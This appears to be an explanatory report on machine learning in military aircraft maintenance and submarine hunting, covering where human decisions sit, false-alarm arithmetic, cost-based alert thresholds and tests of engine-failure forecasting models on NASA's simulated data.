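# AI in military maintenance and anti-submarine warfare: delegated decisions and oversight

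## The two uses and the decisions inside them

Armed forces use machine learning, software that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases, in equipment maintenance and anti-submarine warfare. In maintenance, programs predict which part of an aircraft, ship or vehicle will fail so that a crew can replace it beforehand. In anti-submarine warfare, which the Sri Lanka Navy says aims to deny an adversary the effective use of submarines, programs help crews distinguish a submarine from the noise of the sea.

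In both maintenance and anti-submarine warfare, a sensor records a signal, software scores it, and a score above a chosen threshold produces an alert. The signals can also be similar, since analysts look for both failing gearboxes and submarine propellers in vibration records. But a maintenance alert may take an aircraft off the flight schedule for a day, while an alert about a submarine may begin a series of decisions that ends with launching a torpedo.

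### One pump, three kinds of maintenance

In April 2018, a hydraulic pump failed on a KC-135, an old US Air Force aerial refueling tanker, as the plane landed at Rota in Spain. According to Federal News Network's *Air Force has high hopes AI can boost aircraft readiness*, the base had no spare, so the tanker sat on the tarmac for five days. The same thing happened with the same pump two dozen times in four years, and the Air Force put the cost of the downtime at $6.6 million.

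Waiting for the pump to break is called reactive maintenance, or "fly to failure" in the words of a hydraulics chief quoted in Mullen's *New maintenance program to save Fairchild, Air Force millions*. The Department of Defense's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2024), a manual for choosing maintenance tasks, accepts it as a common plan for parts that have little effect on readiness or safety, but a pump that can strand a tanker abroad affects readiness too much to qualify.

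Preventive maintenance replaces a pump after a fixed number of months or flying hours, whatever its condition. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, gives the example of a tyre that a garage changes every 30,000 miles or three years. Planners like a fixed schedule, but it means discarding pumps that still work, and it doesn't help when one wears out before its scheduled replacement.

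Predictive maintenance replaces the pump because data suggest that it will soon fail. In the United States it is part of a wider programme, condition-based maintenance plus (CBM+), which bases maintenance on evidence of need. The Department of Defense's *Condition-Based Maintenance Plus for Materiel Maintenance* (2020) directs managers to shift from unscheduled repairs at failure to work planned from data. GAO points out that all three kinds of maintenance can coexist on one aircraft, because different components may suit different kinds.

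The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *About CBM+* distinguishes two ways of making the forecast. One, called enhanced reliability-centred maintenance, analyses past failures. The other analyses data from sensors on the aircraft for signs that a part is getting worse. The KC-135 dates from the 1950s and has few sensors, so its forecasts rely mainly on records, and Mullen describes 16 years of maintenance dates and flying hours. Air Mobility Command, which operates the KC-135, expected records to support about 80% of its programme across its aircraft and sensors the other 20%.

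A forecast based only on records estimates how long a pump of a given type, in a given position on a given aircraft, tends to last. It uses no data on the condition of the individual pump. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) distinguishes predictive from preventive maintenance by the use of data to determine a component's condition. By that test, the method used for most of the Air Mobility Command programme looks rather like preventive maintenance with a better-chosen interval. The difference matters to a mechanic who doubts a prediction, because a sensor-based alert can be checked against the sensor trace, whereas after a records-based forecast the mechanic may open the panel and find a pump that works perfectly well.

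### From a sensor reading to a released aircraft

If a pump has sensors, they record its behaviour in flight, and the readings can show how fast it is deteriorating. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AMC Planning Large Expansion of Predictive Maintenance Effort* describes this method on the C-5 cargo aircraft. After landing, someone uploads the data to PANDA, the Air Force's software for predictive maintenance. *Enterprise AI for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, published by C3 AI, which helped build PANDA, says the software decodes the data and raises alerts automatically. A user then examines the evidence behind each alert to confirm that the part is degrading. The intended process, as the vendor describes it, therefore puts a human check directly after the alert.

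An inspection of the pump itself may follow, and the time for it is limited. Engineers call the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the failure the P-F interval, for "potential" and "functional" failure. In the Department of Defense's worked example, a brake pad worn down to 1/16 of an inch has another 40,000 miles before braking suffers, and a crew checks it every 10,000 miles. At worst, the sign appears just after one check, and the crew finds it at the next with 30,000 miles left. If the P-F interval is *T* and the gap between checks is *I*, the crew gets a warning of at least *T* − *I*, provided the checks reliably detect the sign.

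That warning has to come early enough for the unit to obtain and fit a spare. GAO gives lead times for spare parts that range from days to years, so a correct alert a week before failure may still leave the aircraft waiting. Military supply systems have usually been set up for units to order a part after the old one breaks, but the US services have begun to let units order ahead of need. Early orders can reduce the stock of spares, because many parts go back to a depot for overhaul, and a unit that orders a replacement while the old part is still flying takes one from the shelf without returning one.

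Once the spare arrives, a supervisor picks a time for the swap and a mechanic does the work. An authorised maintainer then reviews the aircraft's records and signs that it is fit to fly, and the pilot accepts it. The maintainer's sign-off is easy to overlook in a discussion of forecasts because it can happen without an alert. If the software missed a fault, the maintainer sees a clean record when deciding whether to sign.

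The Inspector General describes the process as a cycle in which people and machines capture, transmit, store and analyse data, act on the analysis, and then track the outcome to improve the next forecast. The tracking depends on mechanics recording what they found when they removed the part.

### Why submarines are hard to find

Radar, radio and GPS signals do not penetrate seawater to any useful depth, as Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* explains, so submarine hunters search mainly by sound. Aaron Amick, a retired US Navy sonarman, writes in The War Zone's *How Warships Hunt For Enemy Submarines From A Veteran Submariner* that sound bends as temperature and density change and bounces off layers of water as if they were solid. This creates wedge-shaped "shadow zones" where a submarine can sit close to a ship and escape its sonar.

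Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound, and the time the echo takes to return gives the distance. Sound travels at roughly 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an echo after 20 seconds comes from something about 15 kilometres away (1,500 × 20 ÷ 2, since the sound goes there and back). But a submarine's crew can hear the pulse from at least twice as far away as the ship can hear the echo, so they have time to turn away.

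Passive sonar listens without sending out sound. It sorts incoming sound by frequency and direction, which helps an operator work out what made it. But a single bearing doesn't give the distance to the source, and sometimes the operator hears only one brief noise, such as a dropped tool or a closing hatch. Whales and heavy weather can also be hard to tell from submarines on some passive systems.

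Aircraft extend the search. A helicopter can lower a dipping sonar on a cable, listen, lift it out and fly to the next spot. Aircraft can also drop sonobuoys, expendable floating sensors that radio underwater sound back to the crew. These keep listening while the aircraft moves on, but the crew can use only as many as it brought. A magnetic anomaly detector picks up the disturbance that a steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field. It works at less than a mile and also responds to shipwrecks. The Federation of American Scientists describes it as a way to pinpoint a submarine that a crew has already detected.

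The search also gets harder as time passes. Amick calls the estimated position of a first contact the "datum", and the submarine may be anywhere in a circle that grows around it. If the submarine travels at eight knots, the circle covers about 200 square nautical miles after one hour and about 800 after two. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute described detection in the open ocean as pitting the hunter's weakness against the submarine's strength.

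### From search to attack

Navies differ in how they divide the hunt for a submarine into steps. The Sri Lanka Navy lists search, locate, classify, track and attack. *Appetite for Creative Destruction*, a Canadian master's study of machine learning for acoustic sensors, uses search, detect, localise, track and attack as chapter headings. Combining the two lists gives six steps: search, detection, classification, localisation, tracking and attack. Crews do not follow these in a fixed order. They may need to locate a contact more precisely before they can classify it, and they return to searching if the contact fades.

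Search means choosing where to look and what to use. Detection means judging that a sound stands out from the background, which creates a contact that may be a vessel. Classification determines what the contact is. Localisation determines where it is, for instance by crossing the bearings from two ships. Tracking means repeatedly deciding which new sounds belong to the old contact. An error here can be serious. If a fishing boat crosses the submarine's path and the track jumps to the boat, the boat will then be labelled "submarine".

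None of this automatically leads to an attack. Amick writes that a captain with a single bearing on a suspected submarine can hold course to avoid revealing the detection, turn towards the contact, or turn away and call for support. A helicopter will probably go out in any case. Each of these steps provides information or safety before anyone fires.

### Written rules and learned models

Both sequences used automation before machine learning. A warning light that comes on when oil pressure drops below a fixed value is rule-based automation. An engineer chose the value, and anyone can read the rule and dispute it. A sonar display that marks every echo louder than its surroundings by a set margin works the same way. With machine learning, developers give a program many past examples, such as sensor records from pumps that failed and pumps that did not, and the program adjusts its own calculations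 until its output fits them. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so people have to test it on new cases to find out how good it is. It may do badly on a kind of failure, or a kind of submarine, that was missing from the examples.

GAO notes that predictive maintenance does not always use AI. GAO's definition covers any use of condition monitoring or historical data to anticipate maintenance needs, which could include a mechanic checking a graph of oil samples. Official labels do little to show which methods need AI. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center says its records-based forecasts use AI and machine learning, but an analyst could estimate a typical service life from dates and flying hours with ordinary statistics.

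Older and newer methods also overlap in submarine hunting. Bryan Clark, a former submariner at the Hudson Institute, told Breaking Defense that AI algorithms had been used in the work for about a decade, and that the most advanced now try to pick weak signals out of background noise. Breaking Defense calls the modern hunt a battle of machines, while Amick gives more credit to operators with headphones. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because in both, software marks possible targets and a person investigates them.

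### Four levels of delegation

How much of a decision a machine takes over can vary from one step to the next, and four levels cover the range.

1. The machine filters what people see. Sonar software discards sounds that it scores as whales or weather and shows the operator the rest.
2. The machine recommends an action. The U.S. Air Force's *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit* describes PANDA's output in these terms, as predictive maintenance recommendations and sensor-based alerts, more than 30,000 of them.
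3. The machine acts unless stopped. A supply program might order a pump at midnight unless a planner cancels the order.
4. The machine acts alone. The same program might order the pump without asking anyone. At the attack step, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it is an autonomous weapon system.

Filtering is in one respect harder to oversee than recommending, though it looks like the mildest of these. An operator can reject a bad recommendation, but a sound that the software filters out never reaches the screen, so the operator has no chance to object. If the software dismisses a submarine as a whale, it has in effect made the classification without anyone reviewing it.

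The time available also changes what a level means in practice, because a system whose recommendations nobody has time to check is close to one that acts unless someone stops it. An Air Force officer told Federal News Network that records-based forecasts could look up to two years ahead, which gives a planner months to question one. For a crew hunting a submarine, the search area around the datum, its last known position, quadruples between the first hour and the second. U.S. Navy planners have sought to compress the "detect-to-engage sequence" further with networked data.

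The table shows the decisions in both sequences. The third column lists who or what could make each decision, and it includes more options than any particular force allows.

| Step | Decision | Who or what could make it | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance: sensor reading | What to measure and keep | Engineers; onboard software | The forecast lacks the evidence it needs |
| Maintenance: alert | Whether the data justify a warning | Analyst; fixed rule; learned model | A needless inspection, or a failing part that stays in use |
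| Maintenance: inspection | Whether the part is really failing | Mechanic; test equipment | A good part comes off, or a bad one stays on |
| Maintenance: parts order | Whether to request a spare now | Planner; supply software | Scarce stock goes to the wrong aircraft, or an aircraft waits |
| Maintenance: replacement | When to ground the aircraft and swap the part | Supervisor; scheduling software | Lost flights and wasted service life, or a failure before the swap |
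| Maintenance: release to fly | Whether the aircraft is safe | Authorised maintainer, then pilot | A failure in flight, possibly with deaths |
| Submarines: search | Where to look, and with which sensors | Commander; planning software | Hours and sonobuoys spent on empty water |
| Submarines: detection | Whether a sound stands out from the background | Sonar operator; fixed rule; learned model | A chase after nothing, or a submarine that passes unnoticed |
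| Submarines: classification | What the contact is | Sonar operator; learned model | A whale or merchant ship becomes a target, or a submarine becomes a whale |
| Submarines: localisation | Where the contact is | Crew; software that combines bearings | Aircraft and weapons go to the wrong place |
| Submarines: tracking | Which new signals belong to the contact | Crew; tracking software | The crew loses the submarine or follows another vessel |
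| Submarines: attack | Whether to fire, and at what | Commander; a weapon after launch | Deaths on a friendly or neutral vessel, or an enemy left free to fire |

For maintenance, the last column depends heavily on the part. The Department of Defense ranks the consequences of failure with safety and environmental law first, then the mission, then money. A worn tyre on a parked truck belongs at the bottom of that ranking, while a part such as the nose gearbox of an AH-64 Apache helicopter belongs at the top. GAO recounts a case in which sensors detected a malfunction in one of these gearboxes that might have failed within a few hours, with two people's lives at stake.

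Errors are also easier to catch in maintenance than in anti-submarine warfare. A mechanic who suspects a false alarm can usually ground the aircraft and inspect the part, which takes a few hours and may mean missing a mission. A sonar crew cannot inspect the object it has detected, which is under water and may be moving away. The crew can learn more by sending an active pulse or dropping another pattern of sonobuoys, but each option takes time or warns the submarine.

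## Calculations of false alarms, missed events and alert thresholds

Most pumps have no fault on any given day, and most noises in the sea don't come from submarines. When faults and submarines are this rare, a model can judge nearly every case correctly and still raise mostly false alerts. This follows from arithmetic and applies to any kind of model.

The detection rate is the share of real cases, such as pumps about to fail, in which the machine raises an alert. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it raises one. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

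The false alarm rate, the share of healthy parts that trigger alerts, is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false. *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Representative Michael Turner told a hearing that ALIS, the F-35 fighter's logistics software, had an 80% false-positive rate. Turner more likely meant that four in five alerts were wrong, a precision of 20%, than that four in five healthy parts triggered alerts.

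### A thousand parts, ten of them failing

In an illustrative set of 1,000 parts, 10 (1%) are about to fail. A model with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 9 of the 10 failing parts and about 50 of the 990 healthy ones. A mechanic who checks all 59 flagged parts finds 9 that are failing, so the precision is about 15%.

The model's accuracy, the share of parts it judges correctly, is 95%. A program that never raised an alert would have 99% accuracy and miss every failure. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) rejects accuracy as a measure for this reason. In its test, a no-skill model missed all 66 failures.

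Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If *b* is the base rate (the share of all cases that are real), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In the example this is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4%. The calculation is quicker in odds. Before an alert, the odds that a part is failing are 1 to 99. An alert multiplies them by *d* ÷ *f*, here 18, which gives 18 to 99. If the false alarm rate were 10%, the multiplier would be 9 and about 92% of alerts would be false. A lecture from the University of Texas at Austin uses this result to warn computer security students.

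Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in intrusion detection. The same is true in the maintenance example. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases precision to only 17%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% increases it to nearly 65%, with about 5 false alerts and 9 true ones.

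A test can overstate a model's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, if failures are far more common in the test set than in a real fleet. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports a test on 100 simulated engines, of which 25 needed maintenance. The model missed one of those 25 and raised false alarms on three of the other 75, an error rate of 4% in each group. Of its 27 alerts, 24 were correct, a precision of 89%. In a fleet where only 1% of engines needed maintenance, the same error rates would give a precision of just under 20%.

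Real figures for the F-35 show a similar pattern. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, published data from February 2017 on the aircraft's health-monitoring system, which mostly reported faults that had already occurred. With an older version of the aircraft's software, the system detected 90% of detectable failures and produced 14 false alarms for every valid maintenance event. With a newer version, it detected 96% but produced 33 false alarms for every valid event.

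The newer version raised false alarms less often, once every 1.03 flight hours compared with every 0.71 hours before, though the requirement was 50 hours. Multiplying these intervals by the ratios of false alarms to valid events shows that valid events came about every 10 flight hours with the older software and every 34 with the newer. Real faults had become rarer, so a larger share of the alarms was false. The comparison is rough because the data were preliminary and covered only 430 flight hours with the newer version, which would include about a dozen valid events. A single failure could also set off several fault codes.

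These alarms led mechanics to remove parts that had not failed and send them to the manufacturer, which tested and returned them, adding to a repair backlog. DOT&E expected a planned filter to reduce false alarms, but not by enough to meet the requirement. The National Interest's *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War* mentions a patch that helped filter the false alarms.

### Trading missed failures for false alarms

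A unit that finds 50 false alerts too many can raise the threshold, but it will then miss more failing parts. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false alarm rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. Each point on the curve is one threshold, ranging from one so high that the model never raises an alert to one so low that it always does. A model no better than chance gives a straight diagonal line between these two points. A good model's curve rises steeply at first because the model can detect many real cases with few false alarms.

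The table shows three thresholds for one imaginary model, applied to the same 1,000 parts.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Low | 98% | 20% | 9.8 | 198 | 5% |

The 65% precision calculated earlier assumed a false alarm rate of 0.5% and a detection rate of 90%. No threshold gives this model both rates, because reducing the false alarm rate to 0.5% lowers the detection rate to 60%. An even higher threshold might reach 65% precision, but the model would miss even more failing parts. Achieving both rates would require a better model, perhaps with better sensors or more examples of failure.

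Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches three more failing parts but adds 45 false alerts, or 15 per extra failure caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds about 186 false alerts per extra failure caught. Whether either move is worthwhile depends on the cost of a needless inspection relative to that of a missed failure. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares whole detectors in this way. One detector had a lower total cost than a rival only if a false alarm cost more than about half as much as a missed stretch of faulty data. The comparison counts every stretch separately, although in practice the first alarm matters most and a repeat alarm may add no cost.

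A ROC curve does not show the base rate of failures, which affects precision. Two squadrons could use the same model at the same threshold and get very different precision because one flies older aircraft with more failing parts.

### Eight sonobuoys listening for eight hours

Sonar software may classify far more cases than maintenance software. Suppose an aircraft monitors eight sonobuoys and a model classifies the sound from each one every 10 seconds. That makes 8 × 6 × 60 = 2,880 classifications an hour, or 23,040 in eight hours. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the rate in the maintenance example, the crew would get about 23 false alerts in those eight hours.

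Many patrols encounter no submarine. If one patrol in 50 encounters one, and the submarine stays within range of one buoy for 10 minutes, the model has 60 chances to detect it. At a detection rate of 50%, the model raises 30 true alerts. It also raises about 1,150 false alerts over the 50 patrols, so about 2.5% of all alerts are correct.

One remedy is to wait for a second alert before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting policies for a similar problem in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Suppose the crew acts only after two alerts in a row from the same sonobuoy. If errors were independent, like coin tosses, the chance of two false alerts in a row would be 0.1% of 0.1%, or one in a million, and the crew would get about one false confirmation every 43 patrols. The submarine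 would still almost certainly trigger two alerts in a row during its 10 minutes.

But sonar errors are unlikely to be independent. If the model misclassifies a merchant ship's propeller as a submarine's, it will probably do so again 10 seconds later. Suppose that after one false alert the chance of another is 80%. The 23 false alerts then come in about five runs, each from one ship or whale, and about four of them contain at least two alerts. The two-in-a-row rule therefore removes only about one of the five false contacts.

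A second buoy nearby may not help much either, since it picks up the same ship. A different type of sensor is more useful. Radar can show that a merchant ship is on the surface, and a magnetic anomaly detector would not respond to a whale. Grouping the alerts by source also helps, because the crew then has five things to investigate instead of 23.

### When to replace a part early

Low precision does not necessarily make alerts useless. That depends on what each error costs. Suppose that replacing a pump early costs $20,000 and a failure in service costs $400,000, including the new pump. Let *p* be the probability that the pump fails before the next chance to replace it. Replacing it now costs $20,000 whether or not it would have failed. Leaving it costs $400,000 × *p* on average, if a pump that survives costs nothing. Replacement is cheaper when

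*p* > cost of early replacement ÷ cost of failure

which here means above 5%. Koutas and Straub (2026), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, give this ratio as a default threshold in predictive maintenance.

Replacing every pump with exactly a 5% chance of failure breaks even, although 19 in 20 of them would have lasted. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the general point that acting on the less likely possibility can be rational, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In the example of 1,000 parts, a part that triggers an alert has a 15% chance of failure on average. Leaving it in place costs about $61,500 on average, three times the price of replacing it.

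Suppose the replacement would cancel a sortie (a single flight by one aircraft) and someone values that loss at $80,000. Early replacement then costs $100,000, and the threshold rises to 25%. Replacing every part that triggers an alert no longer makes sense, though the model and the parts are the same. If a failure would also cancel the sortie, the cost of a failure rises to $480,000 and the threshold falls to about 21%.

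Another version of the rule appears in *From Data to Decision* (2025), on failures in optical networks, and in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on computer security alerts. This version sets the threshold at the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. With costs of $20,000 and $400,000, this gives 4.8%, slightly below the correct 5%, because it leaves out the cost of a correct alert, which in maintenance still leads to a $20,000 replacement. A miss therefore costs $380,000 more than a correct alert, and 20 ÷ (20 + 380) gives 5%. Elkan warns against measuring different costs from different starting points, as the first calculation does.

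Having a mechanic check the part is an alternative to replacing it immediately or waiting. If a reliable check cost $2,000, checking all 59 alerts and replacing the 9 failing parts would cost about $300,000, compared with nearly $1.2 million for replacing all 59 unchecked. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) tested sending doubtful cases to people. As the penalty for a miss rose from 5 to 50 units, the maximum worthwhile cost of a human review rose from 0.82 to 4.35 units. In its maintenance case, sending 34.1% of ambiguous cases to technicians cut expected breakdown costs by 65.3% compared with adjusting the threshold alone.

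### Who sets the threshold

Mechanics replace a pump with a 10% chance of failure if the alert threshold is 5%, but leave it in place if the threshold is 25%. The value that someone assigned to a sortie determined the threshold, perhaps months before a mechanic saw the aircraft. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes part of the maintenance decision, even if a mechanic approves every replacement. The mechanic never sees the parts that scored just below the threshold, just as a sonar operator never hears the sounds that the software filters out.

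*Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that the default threshold is 50% and that this is most likely not optimal. Under the replacement rule, 50% would be right only if a failure cost exactly twice as much as an early replacement. An engineer who keeps the default accepts that ratio, probably without knowing it.

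*Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) describes a program that chooses the most serious outcome whose probability exceeds a threshold. For one component, the probabilities were 40% for "use as is", 22% for "rework" and 38% for "scrap". The program chose "scrap" at a threshold of 30%, but would have chosen "use as is" at 39%.

In submarine hunting, different decisions need different thresholds. Wasting a sonobuoy matters much less than missing a submarine, so a crew might reasonably drop another one when the probability that a submarine is present is only a few per cent. Firing a torpedo at that probability would be reckless. If the software shows only "submarine" or "no submarine", the crew cannot tell which of these actions the evidence supports.

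### Limits of the cost rule

The rule requires a probability, which many maintenance models do not produce. Jamshidi, Kim and Arif (2025), in *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods*, found that most studies predict remaining useful life, the time left before failure, and only a few estimate the probability that equipment will run for a given period without failing. Suppose a model predicts that a pump will last 40 more hours, and the next chance to replace it is in 10 hours. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 hours, the chance that the pump fails before it can be replaced is about 0.1%. With a standard deviation of 20 hours, the chance is about 7%, which is above the 5% threshold.

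When a model gives a probability, that probability may be poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the parts given a 10% probability of failure go on to fail. Elkan notes that one common method, the naive Bayesian classifier, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking cases in roughly the right order. He suggests finding a working threshold by trial on real cases, which is difficult with few failures to learn from. When Koutas and Straub tuned thresholds on small samples, the smallest with only 10 failure histories, the tuned thresholds could perform substantially worse than the untuned default. An aircraft fleet maintained to avoid failures may not have many more than 10.

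Developers often train a model on equal numbers of failing and healthy parts because real failures are so rare. In that artificial population, a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that a part is failing. In a fleet where 1% of parts are failing, the odds become 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%, and the pump should stay on. Elkan gives a formula for this correction, but it assumes that only the base rate has changed and that failing parts still produce the same readings. A move to a dusty airfield could break that assumption. At sea, the base rate may be little more than a guess, since a navy rarely knows how many submarines are in the area.

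The rule also leaves out everything after the next decision, as Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*. Waiting usually postpones a replacement rather than avoiding it. If a $20,000 pump lasts 1,000 flying hours on average, postponing its replacement by 10 hours saves about $200, while a failure in those 10 hours would add $380,000. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of failure in that time is below about 0.05%, a hundredth of the simple threshold. The 5% rule makes more sense for a single choice, such as whether to replace a pump before a deployment during which it can't be replaced.

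Koutas and Straub built a rule that includes the savings from postponement. In simulations of replacement, the rule needed no tuning and cost much less than the simple default. They acknowledge that it tends to prompt action too early because it does not account for the better information that may come from waiting longer.

Some harms cannot be priced. Elkan notes that costs can be measured in units other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, but the rule still needs both errors on one scale. A planner who valued the Apache gearbox failure, which put two lives at stake, at $20 million would replace a $20,000 part once its probability of failure reached 0.1%. At $100 million, the threshold would be 0.02%. Failures are too rare for anyone to check whether a model can distinguish between these two probabilities. This is a good reason to rank safety above money, as the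 Department of Defense does, instead of converting one into the other.

Assigning values to errors is even harder for a decision to attack. If sinking a neutral ship were considered as bad as letting a submarine escape, the formula would permit firing whenever the probability that the target is a submarine exceeded 50%. If it were considered ten times worse, the threshold would be 91%. The calculation can't determine which ratio is right, and the people harmed by an error may have no part in choosing it. The crew of a merchant ship may not know that someone is tracking them, whereas a pilot who distrusts a pump can refuse the aircraft.

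## Laboratory tests of models that forecast equipment failure

The rule for replacing a part early depends on an estimate of how soon the part will fail. Most models give that estimate as remaining useful life, in hours or cycles (usually flights). Researchers test these models mostly on simulated engines, because few real records cover a part's use up to failure.

### From sensor histories to an alert

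Suppose a developer has the histories of 100 engines that ran until they failed, with temperatures, pressures and speeds from every flight. The developer labels each flight with the number of flights the engine had left. If an engine failed after 200 flights, flight 150 gets the label 50. The model has to estimate the label from the readings.

One flight's readings are weak evidence of wear, because a hot day can raise a temperature reading as much as wear does. Developers therefore cut each engine's history into overlapping stretches, a method called a sliding window. With a window of 50 flights, the first stretch covers flights 1 to 50 and the second covers flights 2 to 51. An engine that lasted 200 flights yields 151 stretches. Developers give each stretch the label of its last flight.

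Training then adjusts the model to bring its forecasts closer to the labels. Many developers cap the labels at 125 cycles because they assume an engine shows no useful sign of wear until it has 125 cycles left. They test the finished model on engines kept out of training. Neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so splitting an engine's windows between training and testing would cause data leakage and make the model look more accurate than it is.

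A single forecast doesn't show how wrong it might be, so Chen and Liu (2025), in *Sequential Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Predictive Maintenance*, trained a model to give five figures. The true remaining life should fall below these figures 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The training penalised errors unequally. For the 10% figure, an overestimate was penalised nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, which pushed the figure down until the true value rarely fell below it. Chen and Liu then fitted a bell curve to the five figures and calculated the probabilities that the replacement rule needs, which are those of failure within one cycle, two cycles and so on up to ten.

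The simplest alert goes off when the forecast of remaining life drops below a threshold, such as 30 cycles. If the middle forecast is 40 cycles and the 10% figure is 25, only an alert based on the 10% figure goes off. The choice of figure therefore affects the number of alerts, just as the threshold does. Jamshidi and colleagues describe another method, in which the model forecasts sensor readings and the software raises an alert if a forecast reading crosses a fixed limit. Nobody can measure remaining life directly, but a mechanic can later compare a forecast reading with the actual one.

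### Failure records and live sensors

Jamshidi and colleagues divide maintenance data into event data (breakdowns and repairs) and condition-monitoring data (such as vibration, oil analysis and temperature). A model built on event data, like the one for the KC-135's pumps, gives every pump of the same type and age the same forecast. If 60 pumps reached 900 flying hours and six failed before 950, the model gives every pump at 900 hours a 10% chance of failing in the next 50, even if it is leaking.

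A model built on sensor data can distinguish a leaking pump from an intact one if the leak affects something a sensor measures. But to train the model, developers need past readings matched to past failures.

Repair records are easier to get but harder to use, because mechanics remove many pumps that still work. When they remove a working pump at 800 hours, the record shows only that it would have lasted longer than that. Counting the removal as a failure makes that type of pump look short-lived. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, instead counts the pump as a survivor up to 800 hours and leaves it out after that. This method assumes that a pump's condition didn't affect whether it was removed. If mechanics tend to remove the pumps that look worst, the remaining pumps will make the type seem more durable than it is.

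### NASA's simulated engines

The usual test data for sensor-based models come from the Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation (C-MAPSS), a NASA program that simulates a large commercial turbofan (a jet engine with a big fan at the front) in the 90,000-pound thrust class. Ramasso and Saxena (2014) explain in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* that researchers needed a simulator because recording a real fault as it grows is slow and expensive, many machines in service lack the right instruments, and owners often cannot share their data.

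In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008) used a formula to simulate engine failure. Each engine started with a random amount of wear and then lost airflow and efficiency exponentially, at a random rate with an upper limit. The data come in four main sets, with one line per flight that lists three settings (altitude, speed and throttle) and readings from 21 sensors.

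| Set | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 | 2 |

The training histories run to failure, but the test histories stop earlier, and the model has to forecast how many cycles each engine had left. In FD001, the easiest set, every engine runs in the same sea-level condition and fails through wear in the high-pressure compressor. FD001 is also the most popular set, used in 22 of the 40 publications that Ramasso and Saxena reviewed. The two reviewers often could not tell how researchers had computed their results, and they warned that some published comparisons were invalid.

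A newer version, N-CMAPSS, uses recorded flights as inputs to the simulator and keeps readings from the whole of each flight. The results are still hard to compare. *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026) found that some researchers kept every reading while others kept one in 1,000, and that some capped the labels differently while others did not report a cap. The best model in its own test had a typical error of only 3.46 cycles, but the labels were capped at between 28 and 43 cycles, depending on the data set, which leaves much less room for error than a cap of 125.

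### A score that punishes late forecasts

"Typical error" here means the root-mean-square error: square each error, average the squares and take the square root. It treats a forecast that is 20 cycles too long the same as one that is 20 cycles too short. For an engine, the first may mean a failure in flight and the second a wasted 20 cycles. NASA's score therefore penalises late forecasts more. If *e* is about 2.718 and *d* is the predicted remaining life minus the true remaining life, the penalty for one engine is

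*e*^(*d*/10) − 1 if the forecast is late (*d* is zero or more)

*e*^(−*d*/13) − 1 if the forecast is early (*d* is below zero)

and the score is the sum over all the engines, so lower is better. Suppose an engine has 30 cycles left. A forecast of 50 is 20 cycles late and adds *e*² − 1, or about 6.4. A forecast of 10 is 20 cycles early and adds about 3.7.

The late forecast therefore counts about 1.7 times as much as the early one. This is a mild preference for safety compared with the earlier pump example, where a failure cost 20 times as much as an early replacement. The penalty also grows so quickly that a few engines can make up most of the total. A forecast 40 cycles late adds about 54, more than eight forecasts that are each 20 cycles late combined.

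The score also does not depend on how much life the engine has left. Predicting 120 cycles when 100 remain adds 6.4, and so does predicting 35 when 15 remain. With an alert threshold of 30, the first mistake does no immediate harm, because later forecasts can still correct it. The second leaves an engine in service without an alert 15 cycles before it fails.

### An engine model for combat aircraft

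Ürgen and Altınel (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance*, present a model for combat aircraft engines, but all of their data come from FD001 and FD004, which are simulations of commercial engines.

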